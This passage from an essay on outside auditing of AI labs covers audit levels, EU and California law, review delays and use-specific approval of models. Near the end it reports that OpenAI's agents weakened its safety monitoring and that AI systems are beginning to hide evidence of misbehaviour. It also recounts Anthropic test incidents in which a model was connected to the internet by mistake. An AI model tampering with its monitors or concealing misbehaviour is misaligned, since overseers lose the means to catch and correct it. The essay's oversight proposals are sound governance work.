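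METR's October review barely reaches level 1, because METR saw only one section of one report. The November assessment has some features of level 2, including internal data and staff interviews, but it covered only one question and Anthropic could decline requests. Neither comes close to level 4, which Brundage and colleagues do not consider feasible yet. Anthropic has announced that it will bring in independent evaluators with greater access than METR had in October. That could bring later reviews firmly up to level 2, provided the evaluators can choose what to look at.

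A level describes the audit rather than the company. An honest company with a level 1 audit may be safer than a deceptive one with a level 2 audit, but outsiders would have less reason to believe the honest company.

### What the law adds

METR has no legal right to be in Anthropic's offices. An AI company that ended a voluntary review would usually be declining to renew an agreement, not breaking one as Iran did when it shut out nuclear inspectors.

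European law partly changes this. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice that Anthropic has signed calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds including supplying misleading information.

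California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does not require outside evaluation. Large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If they redact a document they are required to publish, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

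The California act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum European penalty for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. Anthropic's plan to sell shares may matter more than either penalty, because investors can sue over false statements in the documents for a share sale.

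All of these penalties require someone to prove that a statement was false or misleading. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its central estimate, so it would be hard to call false. It is less clear whether leaving out that a higher figure was plausible made the statement misleading, and outsiders could ask that only because METR had read the private version.

Employees are the other likely source. Both the EU and California protect some people who report dangers or breaches. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that the companies are not being nearly careful enough, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson mainly criticized the companies' safety culture and did not accuse OpenAI of falsifying its reports. But someone in that job would be among the first to know if a report left out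 something important. The Volkswagen employee who spoke to CARB similarly knew what the road tests could not show.

### Approval for a particular use

Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR published its second review of the report 113 days later, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models. If METR's estimate is right, the progress made in those 113 days would have taken more than seven months at the old rate. Even if the review was correct in every detail, readers might learn little from it about the models Anthropic's staff were using on the day it was published.

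The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. If a company made one significant change a week, about 30 reviewers could repeat the assessment for every change. The money for that exists, but each result would still arrive 11 weeks after the change.

A better approach is to approve a model for a particular use, under stated conditions, and suspend the approval when those conditions no longer hold. The approval would name the model version, who may use it, which safeguards must be on, and what the model can connect to. The company would have to monitor those conditions and report any change, and someone outside it would need the power to withdraw the approval.

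Two of Anthropic's own disclosures show why a model's use matters as much as the model itself. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters were off for chats with its contractors. An assessment of the model with its filters on would not have applied to those chats. In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had switched off certain safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. If anyone had been checking, approval for "tests without safeguards on an isolated network" would have lapsed as soon as the network stopped being isolated. One of the incidents, which Anthropic's first search missed, went unnoticed for about seven months.

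AI companies change their systems constantly, so a rule that suspended approval after every change would stop them from working. The terms of approval would have to distinguish changes that need a new review, such as a more capable model or a new connection to the outside world, from those the company only has to record. Companies would be tempted to describe large changes as small ones, as employers in New York City can describe a decisive score as a minor factor, so inspectors would also need to check a sample of the recorded changes.

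A company also has to lose something when approval is withdrawn. CARB could keep Volkswagen's new models off the market, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw an AI model sold in Europe. These powers matter little for a model the company never planned to sell. Anthropic's report covered a system called Model 2, which the company has no plans to release, and METR's estimate of faster progress depends partly on unreleased models that Anthropic's researchers already use. For these models, approval would have to cover use inside the company, which no regulator currently licenses.

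A monitored system can also change without an order from management. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its own AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Earlier that month, METR had argued that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A company could give a reviewer a cryptographic commitment to its monitoring software on the day of approval. Each week the reviewer would compare the commitment with the software actually running, using a connection that the company's agents cannot alter. Any unexplained difference would suspend the approval until a person had found out who or what made the change.
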